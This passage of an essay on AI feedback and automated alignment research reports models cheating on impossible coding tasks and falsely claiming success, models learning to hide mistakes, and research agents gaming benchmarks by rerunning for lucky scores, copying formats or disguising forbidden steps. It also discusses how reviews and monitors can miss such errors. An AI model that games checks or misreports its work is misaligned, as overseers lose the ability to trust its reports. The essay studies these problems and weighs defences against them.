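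If the AI and the people disagree on 12% of the shared comparisons, an estimate that combines the AI labels with the 1,000 human labels is about as precise as one from 2,100 human labels. The large AI sample has little random error, and the human labels are needed only to measure the average difference between the AI's judgments and the people's. But if they disagree on 35%, the measured difference is so noisy that the 1,000 human labels alone would give a more precise estimate.

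Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. Their main method adjusts the loss used in direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model:

corrected loss = L_AI − (1/n) Σ wᵢ [ℓᵢ(AI label) − ℓᵢ(human label)].

L_AI is the average loss on the large AI-labelled set. The sum runs over the n comparisons with human labels, and ℓᵢ is the policy's loss on comparison i, computed once with each label. If the two labels agree, the comparison adds nothing to the sum. The weight wᵢ adjusts for differences between the two sets of answers, so a pair that is twice as likely in the AI-labelled set as in the human-labelled set counts double.

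The researchers tested the method with deliberately biased AI judges that agreed with the trusted labels 63% to 67% of the time. They set the share of trusted labels at 20%. The table shows how often a policy's answers beat a comparison answer.

| Task and bias of the AI judge | Trusted and AI labels simply mixed | Corrected | Trusted labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews; favours the first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
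| Summaries; favours length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue; favours its own style | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction helped in every case, closing about 29% to 54% of the gap. However, the trusted labels in these experiments came from other models, not people. The main comparisons also omit a policy trained on the trusted labels alone, so they don't show how much the biased labels added.

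With real people, the method would correct the AI's labels towards whatever those people prefer, including any bias they share towards confident prose. Weighting also cannot correct the labels for kinds of answers that no human has judged, which is a problem once training changes how a policy writes. The method is most useful where human judgement is accurate but expensive.

### Tasks on which human judgement is flawed

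Some of the most important judgements about AI systems don't meet that condition. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses plans to have AI agents do an increasing share of alignment research, with each generation helping to assess whether the next is safe. It argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

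The argument concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people do it well even if they can't explain how. Deciding whether a test on a weak model provides any evidence about a much stronger one is fuzzy and hard to supervise. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistaken judgements. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, after experiments and a better theory undermined it. But finding out that an AI safety assessment was wrong could require releasing a dangerous system. Evaluators therefore lack the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expert intuition.

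Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI research may be harder to catch:

- Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss.
- AI agents make kinds of mistakes that people don't expect.
- Their work may depend on arguments that people cannot follow.
- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
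- They produce so much research that reviewers have less time for each result, and connections between results are harder to see.

Suppose an agent's papers contain 80 obvious errors, each with a 90% chance of being caught, and 20 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. Reviewers catch 74 of the 100. If training removes errors as often as reviewers catch them, about 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain, and reviewers will catch only 9 of those 26. The research has improved, and 17 errors go undetected instead of 26. But reviewers now catch 35% of the errors instead of 74%, so a clean review means less than it used to. Total undetected errors would rise only if training also taught the agent to hide its mistakes, as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to do.

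There is also some evidence of shared mistakes. In the study of scientific reviews, AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this matters even when every paper is sound, because people still have to combine the results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten papers each triple the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance that it has secret goals falls to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose the papers all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they would look equally reassuring whether or not the system had secret goals. The chance that it has them is then about 1 in 11.

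Debate and decomposition are limited because someone still has to judge how relevant an experiment is, and experts may disagree. Existing methods also have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Splitting the task helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how often that is true in alignment research.

The argument shows how a safety assessment could fail, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. Many current errors are still fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Such behaviour is easy to detect when a task is impossible, because any claim of success must be false, but open-ended research rarely offers such a clear test.

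### What a measure makes possible

Chen and colleagues showed how well AI agents can do research when success is measurable. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours and see what other agents had tried.

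The score combined three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the new method closed. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

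The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. After an average of 6.4 hours, they also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people had proposed methods. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

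Much of the agents' advantage came from being able to test ideas quickly. Starting from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results. In the TASTE study, models were poor at predicting experts' views of research proposals, but here the agents didn't need to judge proposals well in advance because they could test many and keep the best.

The measure also made cheating easier to control. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). Most of the cheating consisted of rerunning a method in the hope of a lucky score, though some agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step. Hidden tests and code checks made these tricks less effective. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

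People still had to decide what to measure. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, their improvements generalised poorly. In another test, a method chosen partly for its novelty did at least as well as earlier methods on the sycophancy benchmarks, but worse in an open-ended audit. Chen and colleagues agree that their result may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. The study therefore doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues, but it does show that turning a vague worry into several good tests can make automated research productive, which is a strong reason to develop such tests wherever possible.

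### Learning from tasks that people can judge

Where no good measure exists, developers can train a system on tasks that people can judge and rely on it to generalise to tasks that people can't. For example, they could train it to predict the results of honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better tests.

A system can learn to do better than its supervisor. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the weak judge could solve only 66.7% of the test problems. A model trained on its verdicts reached 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the verdicts closed 56% of the gap between the judge's own score and that ceiling, or 76% with the critic. The stronger model probably already had much of the necessary ability, and the verdicts helped bring it out. But without the critic, further training made the model worse, and the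 researchers could tell when it had peaked only because they had the correct answers.

The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on unfamiliar tests and larger models. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The improved model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help to align a stronger one. However, the researchers could measure success in every case, so the experiments don't show whether the methods would work on tasks that nobody can assess.

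Bowkis and colleagues think good performance on fuzzy tasks such as writing is also weak evidence, because people can judge writing fairly well and developers can train on their judgements directly. Predicting the results of honesty tests has a different problem. If the tests don't measure honesty, a model can learn to predict them perfectly without learning what makes a system honest. Developers would need either a theory that predicts how training generalises or some way to check performance on the harder task.

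Developers could first test a training method on tasks that are hard for most people but that experts can judge. Non-experts would supervise the training, and experts would check how well the system had learned to do what the non-experts couldn't assess. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended, so that the answer is known but the model hasn't seen it. If a method repeatedly passed such tests, developers would have better grounds for using it on problems that no expert can yet judge, though they would still be extrapolating from problems that experts can judge.
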